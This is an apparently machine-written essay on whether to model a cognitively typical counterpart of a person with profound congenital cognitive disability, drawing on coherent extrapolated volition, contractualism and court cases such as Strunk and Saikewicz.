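# Modelling what a person with profound congenital cognitive disability would want if cognitively typical

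## Who are the people in question, and what does it mean to extrapolate someone's wants?

Some people are born with a cognitive disability so severe that they never acquire language or become able to weigh a complex choice. Others have to decide where they live, who looks after them and whether they have surgery. Under one family of proposals, the decision-maker asks what the person would want with typical cognition and acts on the answer. Judges have used this idea in guardianship cases as a form of substituted judgment (choosing what an incompetent person would choose if competent). Moral philosophers have a related idea, the idealised adviser, a fully informed and rational version of a person whose advice determines what is good for the actual person. Extrapolating wants has also come up in the design of artificial intelligence. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent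 system act on the wants humanity would share under improved conditions, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

When applied to someone who has never been able to make such choices, all of these require imagining an unimpaired counterpart, supposedly the same person with a typical mind. Before asking what that counterpart would want, it helps to know who the actual people are and what extrapolating a want involves in easier cases.

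### The diagnosis

"Profound congenital cognitive disability" is a descriptive term. The nearest diagnostic label is the profound level of "disorder of intellectual development" in the eleventh revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). According to the definition reproduced in Find-A-Code's *6A00.3 Disorder of intellectual development, profound*, the condition begins during the developmental period, and both intellectual functioning and adaptive behaviour (the conceptual, social and practical skills of daily life) are about four or more standard deviations below the mean. People at this level have very limited communication, learn basic concrete academic skills at most, and typically need daily support in a supervised setting.

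Existing IQ tests cannot reliably distinguish between people who score below 40, four standard deviations below the mean of 100, so clinicians use adaptive behaviour alone to tell "profound" disability from the neighbouring level, "severe". Older definitions used IQ scores, and MSD Manuals' *Levels of Intellectual Disability* still puts the profound level at an IQ of 19 or below.

Much of the research concerns an overlapping group, people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD), who also have severe motor impairments and often have epilepsy or impaired sight or hearing. Researchers disagree about who belongs to this group. The scoping review *Health problems in children with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities* found studies that set the IQ limit anywhere from under 20 to under 35. The Swedish study *Residential care staff are the key to quality of health care*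 lists causes including chromosomal abnormalities, brain malformations, lack of oxygen, fetal infection, progressive brain disease and severe accidents in early life. The last two can occur after birth. A child injured at the age of two does not have a congenital disability, but he is still never-competent (he has never had the capacity to make the kind of decision in question), and most of what philosophers say about the congenital case applies to him too.

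Nobody has a firm count of people with profound intellectual disability. The ICD-11 cut-off is the 0.003rd percentile, which would mean three people in 100,000 if scores followed the normal curve throughout. They evidently don't, since the Swedish study cites an estimate of about 80 per 100,000 for PIMD alone. *An international field study of the ICD-11 behavioural indicators* (Lemay, Kogan and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that between 0.62 and 3 per cent of people worldwide have a disorder of intellectual development, and *Persons with intellectual and developmental disabilities* (Pinals et al., 2021) cites a share of 1 to 2 per cent of that population at the profound level. Multiplying these gives about 6 to 60 per 100,000. This range is tenfold and still excludes the Swedish figure, which suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the definition. Even the low end would mean hundreds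 of thousands of people worldwide.

According to UNH Institute on Disability's *Abilities Based on Level of IDD*, people with profound cognitive disability may use objects for a purpose, learn to sort and match, and understand simple instructions and gestures. They express desires without words or symbols, and they enjoy the company of family members and others they know well, so they can tell those people from strangers. They show pleasure and distress through their faces, voices and posture. Many like particular foods, places or pieces of music and turn away from others. *Recognising Basic Health Literacy Capabilities* calls people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) a very heterogeneous population.

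Reading these signs requires knowing the person for a long time. *Parents' knowledge of their child with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities*, a synthesis of earlier studies, starts from literature suggesting that parents have unique knowledge of their child that is crucial to good care. Van der Weele and Bredewold (2024), in their correction to *What's Good About Inclusion?*, write that for anyone else, finding out what people with PIMD need and want tends to be "exceedingly difficult".

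### How philosophers have described them

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who has written at length on the moral status of people with severe cognitive disabilities, gave a much bleaker description of them in 1996, writing that they lack self-consciousness and are "almost entirely unresponsive to their environment and to other people". Vehmas and Curtis (2017), in *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status*, quote the line as an example of philosophers setting diagnostic criteria aside and using lay terms. McMahan's wording is more guarded in his later *Radical Cognitive Limitation*. There he asks the reader to suppose that some human beings have psychological capacities and potential comparable to, or lower than, those of animals such as chimpanzees, and that in at least some of them the cause is congenital and genetic. He calls these people the "radically cognitively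 limited".

Vehmas and Curtis consider McMahan's empirical claims "highly problematic" but do not examine them in detail. Instead, they object to how he shields the claims from evidence. McMahan told them in personal communication that he meant the comparison with animals as a conceptual claim, true by definition of the group he had in mind. They reply that a definition that picked out no actual people would not be worth discussing, so facts about actual people matter. In their view, most people with PIMD are persons in the full moral sense, and very few are likely to be incapable of significant emotional and social interaction.

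The clinical descriptions support them on responsiveness. The standard picture of the profound level includes responses to other people, such as a woman brightening when her brother comes in. Someone may still fit McMahan's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes the debate over whether anyone does. Eva Kittay, a philosopher and the mother of a cognitively disabled daughter, argues that there is no reason to assume that any human being is so limited. McMahan replies that the brain develops continuously before and after birth, and that in some people development very probably stopped before the morally relevant capacities appeared. The entry stipulates a category of "radical cognitive disability" for the sake of the debate, but warns that even if McMahan is right, it is extremely hard to know that any particular person belongs in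 it.

The dispute is about moral status, but it also matters for extrapolation. A modeller would have almost nothing to start from if a person were almost entirely unresponsive. But the people clinicians describe have likes, aversions and attachments, which give a modeller at least some basis for an account of what they would want.

It is hard to establish how much more they have, because assessment is weakest for people with the most severe disabilities. ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, both direct clinicians to grade severity by adaptive behaviour. Yet Drijver, Didden and Schuengel (2025) point out in *Reliability and Validity of the Diagnostic Instrument on Adaptive Behaviour* that the usual instruments barely register differences within this group. The Dutch norms for one such instrument stop at two standard deviations below the mean. For another, only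 23 of the 2,560 people in the norm groups had an intellectual disability.

Drijver and her colleagues built a questionnaire for this range and asked care staff to complete it for 73 adults in Dutch residential care, 19 of them at the profound level. Two staff members who scored the same adult agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement). On a scale from 1 to 5, the profound group averaged 1.51 and the severe group 2.42, but the highest score in the profound group (1.96) was above the lowest in the severe group (1.53).

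These numbers are encouraging for care planning but less useful for finding out what goes on in someone's mind, since staff score what the person does and not what he or she might be capable of. The study also excluded adults who were functionally blind, had severe hearing loss or had a severe impairment of all four limbs. Lemay and colleagues also reported good agreement when clinicians in India, Italy and Sri Lanka tried ICD-11's behavioural indicators, a substitute for standardised tests where none are available, on 206 children and adolescents, but they too excluded participants with severe motor impairments. So the evidence of agreement comes mostly from people who can move well enough to show what they understand. It is thinnest for those with PIMD, among whom a person who understands more than she can express will look much like one who does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy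 says more generally that, with the possible exception of extreme cases such as anencephaly (in which most of the brain never forms), nobody can easily infer a missing capacity from missing behaviour or brain activity.

### Extrapolating a want

A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want under improved conditions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI systems pursue the right goals, gives an example. Someone asks a friend for orange juice. The friend finds none in the refrigerator but sees some lemonade, imagines what the person would ask for if they could also see inside, and brings the lemonade.

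In this ordinary step, the friend already has a want, roughly for something cold and sweet, but lacks a fact. The helper has a model of what the friend would choose if they knew that fact, and has probably watched the friend make choices for years. If the model is wrong, the friend can say so and refuse the lemonade.

Yudkowsky's version extends this in three directions. The first is knowledge, as with the lemonade. The second is argument. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time, and his extrapolated volition takes account of that talk even if it never happens. The third is self-knowledge, with some added self-control. Arbital gives the example of someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness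 towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

The entry on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this thinking took shape, treats the idea as a theory of what is right and limits which imagined changes count. It excludes changes made by a pill or by an argument that works by hacking the brain, as some pattern of spinning pixels conceivably might. If a man imagines taking a drug that would make him want to kill people, he should not conclude that killing would then be right for him, because the extrapolation starts from the mind he has, not the one the drug would give him. So some imagined changes develop a mind, and others replace it. Anyone who proposes to imagine a disabled person with typical cognition has to hold that this very large change is of the first kind.

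### Wanting without a record

Dementia is a poor guide to profound congenital cognitive disability, though it is the case most people think of first when they hear of deciding for someone who cannot. A woman with advanced dementia cannot weigh a treatment now, but for most of her life she could. She may have signed a directive, or told her children after a friend's funeral that she would never want to die like that. Relatives who ask what she would choose if she were competent again are asking about values she actually held, and they have evidence of them.

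Even with a signed directive, philosophers have long disputed whether the earlier self has authority over the later one. The woman who signed it may have dreaded a condition in which the woman she became seems content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes such once-competent people from its discussion because they raise separate issues about identity and the loss of mental function. Their difficulty is a conflict between two sets of wants within one life, whereas a never-competent person has no earlier competent self to consult or overrule.

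For such a person, each of the three directions soon fails. Survival statistics do not inform someone who has no concept of survival. Following an argument requires language, or at least the ability to follow a chain of reasons. Correcting one's motives by examining them requires the ability to think about them. The lemonade method assumes a mind that already holds considered wants and lacks only some input. Here the extrapolation must supply the capacity to hold such wants, and then find a source for their content. This is why proposals that began with better-informed people end up with an unimpaired counterpart, and why it is an open question whether people with profound disabilities belong in CEV's extrapolation base, the set of beings whose volitions the system would extrapolate.

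Competence is always competence for some kind of decision, though, and a person who has never been competent to make one kind of decision can still have clear wants of another kind. Ana, an invented example, is a 30-year-old woman with a profound congenital cognitive disability. She loves water and will stay in a bath until it goes cold. One kind of music calms and delights her, and other kinds leave her indifferent. She pulls away when strangers touch her.

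Suppose the bath at Ana's home is broken and there is a warm pool nearby she has never seen. Her carer can reason as the helper at the refrigerator did: Ana likes warm water, she does not know about the pool, and if she did she would want to go. If the carer takes her, Ana's face and body will show within a minute or two whether the guess was right. This is extrapolation in the ordinary sense, and it does not require an imagined counterpart.

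Now Ana falls ill, and her doctors can offer a painful treatment that may prolong her life. Her carers can predict with some confidence that she will hate the pain and fight being touched by strangers. They also know that more years would probably bring more water and music, which she would enjoy as they came. But to want the treatment for the sake of those years, or to refuse it despite them, she would need some idea of her own future and of the chance of losing it, and as far as anyone can tell she has never had either. A woman who developed dementia at 70 might have told her family how much pain she would accept for another year. Ana has never expressed a preference of that kind, and her carers cannot try the treatment as they tried the pool, because by the time her response was clear she would already have gone through much of it.

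## Why model a cognitively typical version of the person?

Ana's carers can act on the wants she has, but the decision about her treatment depends on things she has no view about. Her wants would give much less guidance to a powerful AI system that is supposed to act on everyone's extrapolated wants, since they don't bear on most of what such a system would decide. Modelling her unimpaired counterpart is one way to supply the views she lacks.

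### Yudkowsky's infants

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) defined CEV as what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together". A system guided by CEV would act where these wishes agreed, taking into account how strong and clear they were as well as how many people held them. In his example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

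He then considered an obvious alternative, in which the system extrapolates each person separately and gives everyone their own wish. He replied, in part, that if the system extrapolated the individual volitions of infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease, it might find that they "lacked the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued", at least as most other people would define rescue.

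Yudkowsky says most about the infant, whose mind at six months contains no wish to become an adult. The expectation that the child will become one comes from its genes and parents. If the system extrapolated the infant's existing wants by adding knowledge and thinking power, it might produce a hugely capable infant who never becomes anything the parents would recognise as a grown person. This could happen even if the calculation were correct, because an individual procedure considers nothing outside the infant unless the infant's own extrapolated volition requires it. Yudkowsky thought that doing this to infants "seems like following philosophy off a cliff", but he admitted that a civilisation of the thirty-second century might see no harm in it.

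The same procedure might give Ana a bath that never goes cold, her favourite music and no strangers for the rest of her life. She might well be content. Her family might still feel that someone had abandoned her, but if the system was based only on her volition, their opinion would have no effect on the result.

Yudkowsky's solution is to let humanity's combined volition decide what happens to the infants. He calls CEV an initial dynamic, meaning a procedure that programmers install first, mainly to work out what procedure humanity would rather have. Programmers who start with separate individual volitions have to decide immediately and permanently what counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other. A collective procedure can still turn itself into an individual one if people's extrapolated volitions favour that, but the reverse is impossible.

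He guessed that humankind might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside the range to grow into it, much as a 6-year-old would have to become an 18-year-old before choosing what to be next. Or it might leave such minds alone. He had little confidence in his judgement here, and wrote that if he answered ten questions like this one, he would not get all ten right. He imagined a Last Judge, a person with the power to stop the system, looking at the bereaved parents of these infants and having to decide whether their grief was a reason to shut it down.

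Yudkowsky's required minimum would change the actual child, whereas the unimpaired counterpart exists only in a model and leaves the actual person unchanged. His example also depends on the infant already being on a course of development that Ana, at 30, is not on. His list groups together people in very different positions and does not mention lifelong cognitive disability, unless "brain-damage cases" is meant to include it.

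Other remarks in the essay count against the counterpart. In answering whether wiser people should have more say, Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self" and that a person's volition cannot reach down and lift the extrapolation up. He also warned that calling a process volition-extrapolating does not make it so, since a programmer could replace a man with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves and call the result his volition. An opponent of the counterpart would say that replacing Ana's mind with a typical one is the same mistake, even if it looks more reasonable.

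A defender could cite his broad reading of "thought faster", which includes thinking smarter and even having more neurons, but that reading covers only "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes". Typical cognition would give Ana language and an idea of her own future, which are hard to describe as faster versions of anything she does now.

His measure of an extrapolation's distance from the person raises the same difficulty. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result if someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, the person as they are now can't understand the result. Almost anything Ana's counterpart wanted on a complex matter would be at a long distance from Ana.

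Yudkowsky thought that distance should weaken a volition's power to require things much faster than its power to forbid them. If people's remote future selves had an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now understands, that would be a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecake. Under this rule, Ana's counterpart could object to things being done to her but could hardly require a painful treatment for her. The rule's standing is uncertain because Yudkowsky revised the essay within two days and moved the rule from the core proposal to a set of suggestions for how a world run by CEV might work.

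The essay mentions an "idealized generic human" that a system might extrapolate instead of real people if most of humanity turned out, when extrapolated, to be nasty. This fallback was not meant to represent a disabled person, and a generic human would have no connection with Ana in particular.

### Who belongs in the extrapolation base

CEV's extrapolation base is everyone now alive, which on its face includes Ana. The argument for this boundary is mostly about fairness between people who disagree. Arbital's defence is that the boundary is a Schelling point, which people can settle on without bargaining because each expects the others to find it obvious. If Evelyn wants to add all mammals and Alice does not, programmers who are trying not to "be a jerk" have no particular reason to side with Evelyn. If Evelyn's extrapolated volition includes concern for animals, some of its influence can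 go toward protecting them.

The entry also gives reasons for caution about including animals. Designers could be wrong that mammals matter in the relevant way, and writing them into the base might make that error permanent. If they are left out, human volitions could still add them later. Extrapolated animals might also have very strange preferences. In the entry's example, they outvote humanity and choose to become god-emperors ruling over other animals that suffer.

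The base also excludes the dead. Their volitions would be less alien than a squirrel's, and some of them contributed to the work, but they cannot object to being left out.

Arbital then discusses why the base should include people who have no power to object. It names very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and cryonics patients (people frozen in the hope of later revival) if they can be revived. It does not name cognitively disabled adults. It gives four reasons for including the powerless: ignoring living people's wishes seems much more jerkish than ignoring those of the dead, these people will be present in the future that the system shapes, their relatives might take offence if they were left out, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

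All four reasons apply fairly easily to Ana. She is alive, she will probably live through some of that future, and leaving her out would require an exception to "everyone now alive". The reason about relatives is the weakest, because if a person lives in an institution and her family is dead or has lost touch with her, nobody would take offence.

But these reasons for counting someone don't settle how to extrapolate her. The examples on Arbital's list make that look easier than it is, because in each case the extrapolation can work from a past, present or expected competent mind. The tribespeople are competent adults who lack some facts, the child will probably grow up, and a cryonics patient was usually competent before death. Ana has never been competent on complex matters and isn't expected to become so.

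A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that living humans are a strong Schelling point and lists several alternatives, including equal weight for "all creatures which can plausibly be extrapolated". Under that rule, Ana would have a place in the base only if someone could construct a plausible volition for her, so she could lose her vote because she is hard to model. She would not face this risk under a rule that gives every living human a vote.

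Even if Ana is included in the base, she might still be removed. If most people turn out to be selfish to the core, Arbital suggests removing any extrapolated decision process that, given unchecked power, "would not bother to extrapolate others' volitions or care about their welfare". This filter is aimed at would-be tyrants, but it might also remove Ana if the system extrapolated her without adding any capacities. She may be attached to people she knows, but as far as anyone can tell, she has no idea of what a stranger would want, let alone of extrapolating it. To keep her in, a designer would have to exempt her or raise her capacities first.

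People with profound disabilities would never outvote anyone, since even on the highest estimate they make up less than a tenth of a per cent of the base. Including them could still help Ana, because coherence depends on strength as well as numbers. Arbital argues that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it if nobody else gains much from it. By the same reasoning, a few volitions strongly opposed to the neglect of people like Ana could be decisive where everyone else was indifferent.

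Engineers are not close to building anything like this. Arbital describes CEV as too difficult a goal for a first advanced AI and suggests that a project's members might agree on it for their second.

### Raising the capacities of every mind

The closest idea to an unimpaired counterpart in the CEV literature comes from Moret's 2023 paper *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, which is mainly about animals. Moret proposes that the extrapolation base should include every sentient being, present and future, and calls this Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

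The procedure starts with a detailed computer model of each individual mind. The system applies "volition-extrapolating upgrades" to each model, such as more knowledge, more time to think and better reasoning. It then works out what the upgraded models would prefer and is guided by the preferences they all share. As new sentient beings come into existence, it adds their volitions to the base. The upgrades change only the models, so a squirrel's model gains the capacity to reflect on what it values while the squirrel's own brain stays the same.

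Moret, drawing on Seth Baum's work, distinguishes three questions that designers cannot leave to the system: whose interests count (standing), how to find out what those interests are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

He takes a generous view of standing and would include in the base anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because some risk of harming a being that matters is worse than none. Ana feels pleasure and distress, so this rule includes her without anyone having to settle whether McMahan or Kittay is right about the limits of any human mind.

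To show why it matters to be in the base, Moret imagines a version of CEV that extrapolates only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the system, and another that extrapolates only men. Everyone else's interests would then count only as far as the chief executive, or men, turned out to care about them. Under ideal conditions they might care a great deal, but few people would want to depend on it. The comparison fits Ana at least as well as it fits a squirrel. If the base contained only people competent to vote, she would depend entirely on other people's concern for her. (How well that concern might protect her is a question for later.)

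Moret briefly mentions people in her position. He takes up Yudkowsky's view that excluding powerless humans would be jerkish, and adds that these humans possibly include "people with severe physical or cognitive disabilities" who cannot express a view on the matter. He does so to argue that leaving out animals would be equally unfair, and he does not work through what the upgrades would do to a disabled person.

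For Ana, the system would begin with a model of her mind as it is. Medical facts would mean nothing to that model, so the system would first have to give it language or an equivalent, a sense of time, and the ability to compare possible futures. Only then could the system add the facts and give the model time to think. The resulting mind could answer the question about the treatment, but it might still love water or might only remember it as people remember a favourite toy.

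Moret's system would then treat the preferences of Ana's upgraded model as one contribution to an agreement among billions about how a superintelligence should behave. Using the model to decide about Ana's operation is a further step that Moret's system would not take, and it is riskier because no other volitions would reduce the effect of a mistake.

Moret expects that the upgraded models might also prefer that the people they came from not be enhanced, or that any enhancement respect their autonomy and preserve their identity, which he thinks is possible even for radical changes. So even if the procedure itself doesn't alter Ana's brain, it could produce a recommendation to do so.

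Moret rejects the objection that squirrels, and people like Ana, have no extrapolated volition because they cannot reflect on their values. The reply is that ordinary humans also lack the necessary capacities, since nobody now alive can consider every argument, shed every bias and report what they would want afterwards. If CEV can supply the missing capacities in a model of a typical adult, it can also supply them in a model of a squirrel, whose mind is simpler and perhaps easier to model.

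The reply is effective against the view that missing capacities automatically rule out extrapolation, because CEV adds capacities for everyone. Yudkowsky's own examples support Moret on how large those additions can be. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Different possible versions of him would write different programs, and the present Fred might not recognise any of those versions as himself.

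But Fred could begin the course. He already follows arguments and changes his mind when he learns something, and an observer could use that record to predict how he would respond as he gradually learned more. There is no comparable record of Ana weighing reasons, so the designer has to choose what kind of reflective mind to build before there is anything to extrapolate, and different designs might give different answers. Moret's reply establishes that a lack of capacity does not rule her out, but not whether anyone could learn much about her from the upgraded model.

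He concedes something close to this for animals. He writes that an upgraded squirrel might have "weird preferences", and that nobody currently knows what they would be. He would still include animals, because he thinks leaving them out raises the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, and because the victims' desire to stop suffering would count heavily against any policy that caused it. That is a strong reason to put sentient beings in the base, but it depends on the part of their volition that needs the least upgrading. Ana already wants pain to stop. Her wishes, like Fred's, can apply to things she doesn't understand. Yudkowsky remarks that Fred would not want anyone to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though Fred has never seen a paperclip. A system could similarly protect Ana by working out which of its policies would hurt her, without adding any new capacities to its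 model of her.

Moret also doubts whether anyone should try to carry out his proposal. A system built to care about many kinds of mind might create a great many of them and then misjudge their suffering, which could turn out worse than if it had never cared about them. People who prefer ordinary CEV might also react badly to an attempt to replace it. Ana could be misjudged in a similar way. Staff who don't know her can miss her distress, and a model built from their records would contain the same omissions.

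### Justifying a decision to someone who cannot object

Moral philosophers reached a similar idea from a different starting point. Contractualists hold that acting rightly means acting on principles one could justify to the people affected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) counts an act as wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement".

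Taken literally, the formula would leave Ana with no standing to complain about anything, because a person who cannot understand a principle cannot reject it. Scanlon avoids this by saying that justifiability to severely disabled people depends on what they could reasonably reject if they could understand the question. He connects this with trusteeship, in which someone else raises objections on behalf of a person who cannot assess reasons.

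Suppose a care home proposes to save money by bathing its residents in cold water. Ana, a resident, cannot argue with the manager, but a trustee can argue for her. The trustee rejects any principle that would allow the change, because warm baths are among the best things in Ana's life and the saving is small. To make this argument, the trustee imagines Ana with the interests she has now, adding only the understanding she would need to defend them. The trustee does not have to imagine what career she would have wanted or how she would have voted.

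Scanlon's version therefore requires much less than a full unimpaired counterpart. It gives contractualists a good reason to want some counterfactual, since without one their theory couldn't account for wronging Ana. It gives less support to a model that replaces her wants with those of a typical adult. The treatment decision is harder than the one about baths, because the trustee has to weigh pain now against pleasure later, and Ana's present interests don't determine how much weight each should get.

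In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own talents or circumstances, a thought experiment he called the original position. He argued that they would insure themselves against being unable to look after their own interests, whether as children or after an injury, by authorising others to act for them. The decision-maker had to follow the person's settled preferences as far as these were known and not irrational. The decision-maker also had to be able to argue that the person would accept the decision, and agree that it was for the best, if their ability to reason developed or recovered.

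Parents can expect to face something like this test in real life. A boy who hated his injections may thank his mother at 25 or tell her she was wrong, and knowing this gives her a reason to be careful. A man who recovers from a head injury can likewise judge his guardian's decisions. Ana will never have the developed reason to do this, so in her case the condition is entirely hypothetical, and the guardian who makes the decision also has to imagine whether Ana would approve.

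Rawls also says that a decision-maker who knows little about the person's preferences should rely on primary goods, the things that people presumably want whatever else they want, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Several of these are of little direct use to Ana. More importantly, Rawls uses this general list instead of trying to reconstruct the individual from too little evidence.

Developers of AI systems have started to write hypothetical agreement into instructions for language models. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a "virtual bargaining" prompt, which tells a model to list the people involved in a situation and the possible actions, then simulate the bargain those people would reach for their mutual benefit. The model is to assume that all the stakeholders can take part in the negotiation, even if the story makes clear that they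 are absent. This is reasonable for an absent neighbour, who has views and would express them if she were at home. If the model applied the instruction to Ana, it would include her in the negotiation but would have to invent what she says.

### The case for the method

A defender of the unimpaired counterpart could argue that the alternatives treat Ana unequally. A system that extrapolates competent adults gives each of them a say over the whole future. If it extrapolates Ana using only her present capacities, she gets a say over baths and music, plus a general vote against pain. If it leaves her out, she depends on other people's goodwill. Raising her capacities in a model gives her a say on the same questions as everyone else, which on this view is what equal inclusion requires. This is a better reason for the method than any hope of accuracy. A designer might admit that the model of Ana's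 volition is poor and still think that a poor estimate treats her more fairly than none.

The method also applies one rule to everyone. Cognitive disability comes in degrees, so a designer who raises the reasoning of a typical adult and of a man with a mild disability would need a reason not to do the same for Ana. Any cut-off would require someone to decide who falls below it, and assessment is least reliable for people with the most severe disabilities. Without a cut-off, a woman who understands more than she can express does not lose her say because a clinician misjudged her.

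Yudkowsky's objection to giving wiser people more weight supports this. He strongly disliked the idea, which he thought "smacks of disenfranchisement", and did not trust programmers to choose whose wisdom counts. He argued that if even the best people are not good enough, the system will have to extrapolate them further, and may as well extrapolate everyone. He was discussing the wisest people, but programmers who decide which minds are too simple to extrapolate would have much the same power.

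His argument against lists of goods is the other main support. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of many components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, where x is a possible state of the world. He thought there were hundreds of them. If a designer writes rough copies of only the first ten into a machine, it will give no weight to the others and will sacrifice any of them for a small gain in those ten. Arbital makes the same point with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which begins with life, consciousness and activity and has well over 25 items. According to the entry, the list is certainly incomplete, and the only way to complete it is to analyse human minds.

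People who write care plans for someone like Ana tend to list safety, comfort and health. A carer working from such a plan might never discover how much one kind of music matters to her. A procedure that starts from her own mind has a better chance of discovering this.

The advantage is smaller for complex choices. The argument against lists works because a typical adult's values are already in his mind and can be extrapolated from it, even if he could never write them all down. But the views of Ana's counterpart on risking pain for a longer life would come largely from the typical capacities that the modeller added. By choosing those capacities, the modeller decides what a normal mind cares about, which brings back much of what a list would have contained, in a form that is harder to inspect.

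Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should not be trained on aggregated human preferences, because even coherent and widely accepted preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. They would instead set explicit minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness for every system, and allow variation only above those. They also doubt negotiated standards, because a fair procedure among people with bad values may endorse those values. Minimum standards like these can be set without working out what Ana would want if she were cognitively typical. But Kazeev and Phan measure competence against the user's goal, and in Ana's case the user would normally be a carer or a doctor, so somebody would still have to say what counts as a good result for her.

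Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. Because they worry about paternalism, they insist that users and communities decide for themselves what a system should pursue. They distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that others impose on the user's behalf. Ana cannot authorise a system to guide her, so somebody else would have to choose every goal it pursued for her. A supporter of the unimpaired counterpart would say that she needs one because its imagined consent is the only consent to such a goal that anyone could claim to have from her.

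## What happened when courts asked what a never-competent person would choose if competent?

American judges have acted on imagined consent of this kind since 1969, when a Kentucky court allowed surgeons to take a kidney from a man who had never been able to consent. Their decisions are the longest practical trial of the method. Unlike a philosopher, a judge deciding a dying patient's case has to settle on what the unimpaired counterpart would say and give reasons, so readers can see where the answer came from.

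### From estates to bodies

Substituted judgment began as a way of giving away a landowner's income. Skinner (1999) recounts in *Tipping the Scales* that English law once divided people with mental disabilities into "lunatics", who had lost their reason and might recover it, and "idiots", who had been born without it and were not expected to gain it. The Crown could keep the profits of an idiot's land until he died. It had to look after a lunatic's land in case he recovered, and could spend the income only on him and his household.

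In 1816 the niece of a lunatic named Hinde asked the Court of Chancery for a larger share of his surplus income. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, wanted to agree but had no authority to give the money away, so he considered what Hinde would probably do if he were able to act. He concluded that no lunatic would want his family "sent into the world to disgrace him as beggars". Hinde had been lucid at times, but Eldon relied on a hypothetical reasonable lunatic instead of looking for evidence of what Hinde had wanted when lucid.

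Later judges asked for evidence of the person's own wishes. In 1844 a New York court refused an allowance for a lunatic's stepdaughter after his nephew testified that the lunatic, when sane, had not thought her entitled to his support. English courts in 1870 and 1888 decided similar requests based on what the lunatic had given, or meant to give, before losing capacity. Someone disabled from birth could leave no such evidence, so these rules gave courts no basis for applying substituted judgment to them.

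In *Strunk v. Strunk*, the Kentucky Court of Appeals dropped the requirement. Jerry Strunk was 27 and had been incompetent since birth, with an IQ of 35 according to *D.C. May Apply Best-Interests Standard for Surgical Consent*, a case note for psychiatrists. His brother Tommy was dying of kidney disease, and Jerry was the only medically suitable donor in the family. A lower court found that losing his brother would harm Jerry more than losing a kidney. The Court of Appeals allowed the operation, holding that substituted judgment covered everything "touching on the well-being of the ward". Jerry had no earlier wishes to consult, so the court reasoned that a sensible person in his situation would choose to donate. It was using Eldon's original method, but for an operation that did not benefit Jerry's own health.

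For the early cases, Skinner draws on Louise Harmon's 1990 article *Falling Off the Vine*, a history of substituted judgment as a legal fiction, meaning something a court assumes to be true so that it can decide a case. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought such fictions useful where a general rule would cause hardship. The philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham thought judges used them to take powers they would not have dared to claim openly. Bentham's worry grows with the stakes, so it is more serious in the Kentucky case, where Jerry Strunk lost a kidney, than in Eldon's, where Hinde lost some spare income.

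### Joseph Saikewicz

Seven years after the Strunk decision, Massachusetts courts had to decide the case of a patient much more like Ana. Joseph Saikewicz was 67 when doctors diagnosed him with acute leukaemia on 19 April 1976. He had lived in state institutions since 1923 and at the Belchertown State School since 1928. The judge who heard the case put his IQ at 10 and his mental age at about two years and eight months. He was strong, could walk and had been in good general health. He made his wishes known with gestures and grunts, and responded only to gestures or touch. Officials traced two sisters, who preferred not to be involved.

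His leukaemia was incurable. His doctors expected that without treatment he would live for weeks or perhaps several months and die without much discomfort. Chemotherapy would make him much sicker at first, because the drugs destroy healthy bone marrow along with the cancer. He would need blood transfusions, and an infection might kill him. He could also expect severe nausea, an irritated bladder, numbness in his hands and feet, and hair loss, although drugs and fluids could relieve some of this. The judge put the chance of remission at 30 to 40 per cent and expected a remission to last two to 13 months. If each month of remission counts as an extra month of life, chemotherapy would add an average of between about two and a half weeks and five months, before allowing for the risk that the treatment would kill him.

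The probate judge appointed a guardian ad litem, someone who represents a person's interests in a single case. The guardian reported the next day that not treating Saikewicz would be in "his best interests". After a hearing on 13 May, the judge listed six considerations against chemotherapy: Saikewicz's age, his inability to cooperate, the probable side effects, the low chance of remission, the certainty of immediate suffering, and the quality of life he could expect even in remission. The considerations in favour were the chance of a longer life and the fact that most people in his position accept the treatment. The judge ordered doctors not to give the chemotherapy.

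The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, upheld the order on 9 July. Saikewicz died of pneumonia on 4 September, apparently without pain. The court published its reasons in November 1977, more than a year after his death.

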